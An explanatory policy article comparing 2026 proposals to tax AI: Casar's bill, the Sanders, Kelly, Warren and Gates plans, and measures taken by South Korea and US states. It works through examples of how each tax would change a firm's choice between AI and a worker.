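*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill under which an AI company would pay each year the larger of 2 percent of the value of the tokens it processed and 3 percent of its revenue from AI. A company that sells all its tokens at market prices would always pay the 3 percent of revenue. A company would owe the token tax only if its tokens were worth more than one and a half times its AI revenue, for instance because it gives many away or uses them itself.

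The rates rise with unemployment. According to PRIA's summary of the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, the measure is U-4, which adds people who have given up looking for work to the official count. The 2 and 3 percent rates apply when U-4 is 5 percent or less. Official unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, and U-4 usually runs a few tenths higher, so the lowest rates would probably apply today. Unlike Choi and Connell's rule, the tax never becomes a subsidy, and its rates don't depend on why unemployment rose. A recession that began with an oil shock would raise the tax on AI, although the Treasury could suspend the tax in an extraordinary national emergency.

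In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, suggests a higher rate, a 10 percent surcharge that he says would roughly match employers' payroll taxes. The table shows how far each rate would move firms' decisions about the $30 worker, assuming that the tax applies to the whole cost of the AI and that the seller passes the full tax on to the firm.

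| Tax | Highest price before tax at which the firm replaces the $30 worker |
|---|---|
| None | $30.00 |
| Rebelo and colleagues, first decade (5.1%) | $28.54 |
| Costinot and Werning, upper rate (3.7%) | $28.93 |
| Casar's bill (3% of revenue) | $29.10 |
| Weinberg (10%) | $27.27 |
| Tax that covers her whole $6 loss (25%) | $24.00 |

At its starting rate, Casar's bill would correct 90 cents of a $6 problem. It would correct less if half the cost of the system went to integration and checking, or if the seller absorbed some of the tax. To bring the limit down to $24, the rate on revenue would have to reach 20 percent. So the bill would mainly raise money, at least until unemployment rose a long way. (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's formula calls for much more. In the earlier example with seven firms, their tax doubles the price of the AI, and if displaced workers lost only a quarter of their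 pay, it would still add more than a third.)

The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, nonprofits and others for full-time jobs with health coverage and paid leave in areas such as child care, housing and infrastructure. For each $100 billion of taxable sales, the tax would bring in $3 billion, enough for 50,000 jobs that cost $60,000 a year each. These jobs could help displaced workers and the businesses they buy from more than the tax itself does, because pay from a new public job counts toward the income those workers recover.

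One provision does target replacement. A company that uses a model released for anyone to run pays the tax itself, but only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs, according to the press release from Casar's office, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). This is close to the tax that economists recommend, and it raises Katz's question of how anyone would prove why a firm used the model.

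### Sanders, Kelly, Warren and Gates

Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would levy a one-time 50 percent tax, paid in company stock, aimed at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026) shows that the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee on June 18. A public fund would hold the shares and could pay out 5 percent of their average value each year. CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* reports his estimate of about $1,000 per person for the first dividends. Paying that to 340 million people would require a fund of almost $7 trillion, so the taxed companies would have to be worth nearly $14 trillion.

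A one-time tax on stock doesn't change the cost of the next token, and employers would see the same prices. It could discourage investment if investors feared another one. Public ownership might also speed up deployment. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, an AI company that cares about society's total gain charges less than one that wants only profit. A government that owned half the shares might push for lower prices.

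Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a bill for his AI Horizon Fund in September. The fund would use new taxes on the largest technology companies' AI and digital advertising to pay for worker programs and higher unemployment benefits (Bramwell, 2026, *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly's Labor-Focused 'AI Horizon Fund'*). The advertising tax doesn't affect whether a firm replaces workers, and customers who find the largest companies' AI too expensive could switch to a smaller seller. The spending addresses the market failures better than the taxes do, because higher benefits give displaced workers cash when they have the least.

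In a magazine column in May, Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed an excise tax on the energy that data centers use, along with a wealth tax and a corporate minimum tax, to fund health care, education and a guarantee of good jobs. An energy tax would encourage companies to build more efficient systems and could pay for the strain that data centers put on local power grids, but it would barely affect a firm's choice between AI and a worker. If electricity were 5 percent of the cost of a $28 system, a 20 percent tax on it would add 28 cents.

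In an August essay, Bill Gates called for taxes on AI tokens and robots but did not name a rate. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*, reports that Gates wants to slow the replacement of workers a little and pay for retraining and a stronger safety net. Former Treasury Secretary Larry Summers had called an earlier version of the idea "protectionism against progress". Gates answers that critics leave out the broader value of work to people and society, and that a richer economy can afford some inefficiency. If losing a job harms families and communities in ways that wages don't reflect, employers ignore that harm too. Acemoglu and colleagues also mention it, but nobody in this debate has measured it.

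Gates would exempt "purely beneficial" uses, such as making medicine cheaper. But a hospital that uses AI instead of staff to read scans makes medicine cheaper by replacing people, so a tax office applying the exemption would have to make the same distinction that Katz thinks it cannot make.

His other argument is that governments will need to replace lost income tax. Rebelo and colleagues reject it because automation in their model raises output and total tax revenue. Muresianu expects the same from AI if it makes the economy more productive. The argument is stronger for marginal tasks. If a firm replaces the $30 worker to save $2, and $3 of her cost was tax, the treasury loses more than it could recover by taxing the firm's entire saving.

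| Proposal | What it taxes | Use of the money | Stage | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casar | AI companies, 2% of token value or 3% of revenue, rising with unemployment | Public jobs and training | House bill, August 2026 | Raises money, slows AI if rates rise far |
| Sanders | Stock of large AI companies, 50%, once | Public fund and dividends | Senate bill, June 2026 | Raises money |
| Kelly | AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies | Worker programs, unemployment benefits | Senate bill, September 2026 | Mainly raises money |
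| Warren | Data center energy, wealth, corporate profits | Health care, jobs, education | Published plan, May 2026 | Raises money, saves energy |
| Gates | AI tokens and robots, with exemptions | Retraining, safety net | Essay, August 2026 | Depends on the rate |

Gordon and Patel complain that the debate has moved to which tax to choose before lawmakers have decided what they want it to do. The table supports their complaint, since most sponsors talk about saving jobs but propose taxes that would do more to fund programs. Faivre and Cen point out that taxes have a procedural advantage, because Congress can pass major tax legislation with a simple majority, while most other AI laws need enough votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. Republicans, who control what happens next, are divided. Rounds opposes taxing AI, but Senator Josh Hawley told Roll Call that the idea was "not bad".

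### Governments that have acted

South Korea acted first, by reducing a tax credit for companies that invest in automation. Commentators called this the first robot tax, though it cut a subsidy and added no new tax. Faivre and Cen cite a study suggesting that the policy could be a cost-effective way to create jobs. The policy is closer to equalizing the taxes on capital and labor than to an automation tax, and officials did not have to decide which machines replaced people. But it also made machines that help workers more expensive.

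US states have focused on data centers. Virginia lawmakers approved a tax tied directly to the electricity data centers use, which Faivre and Cen describe as apparently the first of its kind in the US. Ohio and Utah have moved to limit their tax incentives or attach conditions to them. These measures respond mainly to the effects on local communities, including higher power bills. In June 2025 an Ohio utility told households to expect their bills to rise by $27, partly because of demand from data centers.
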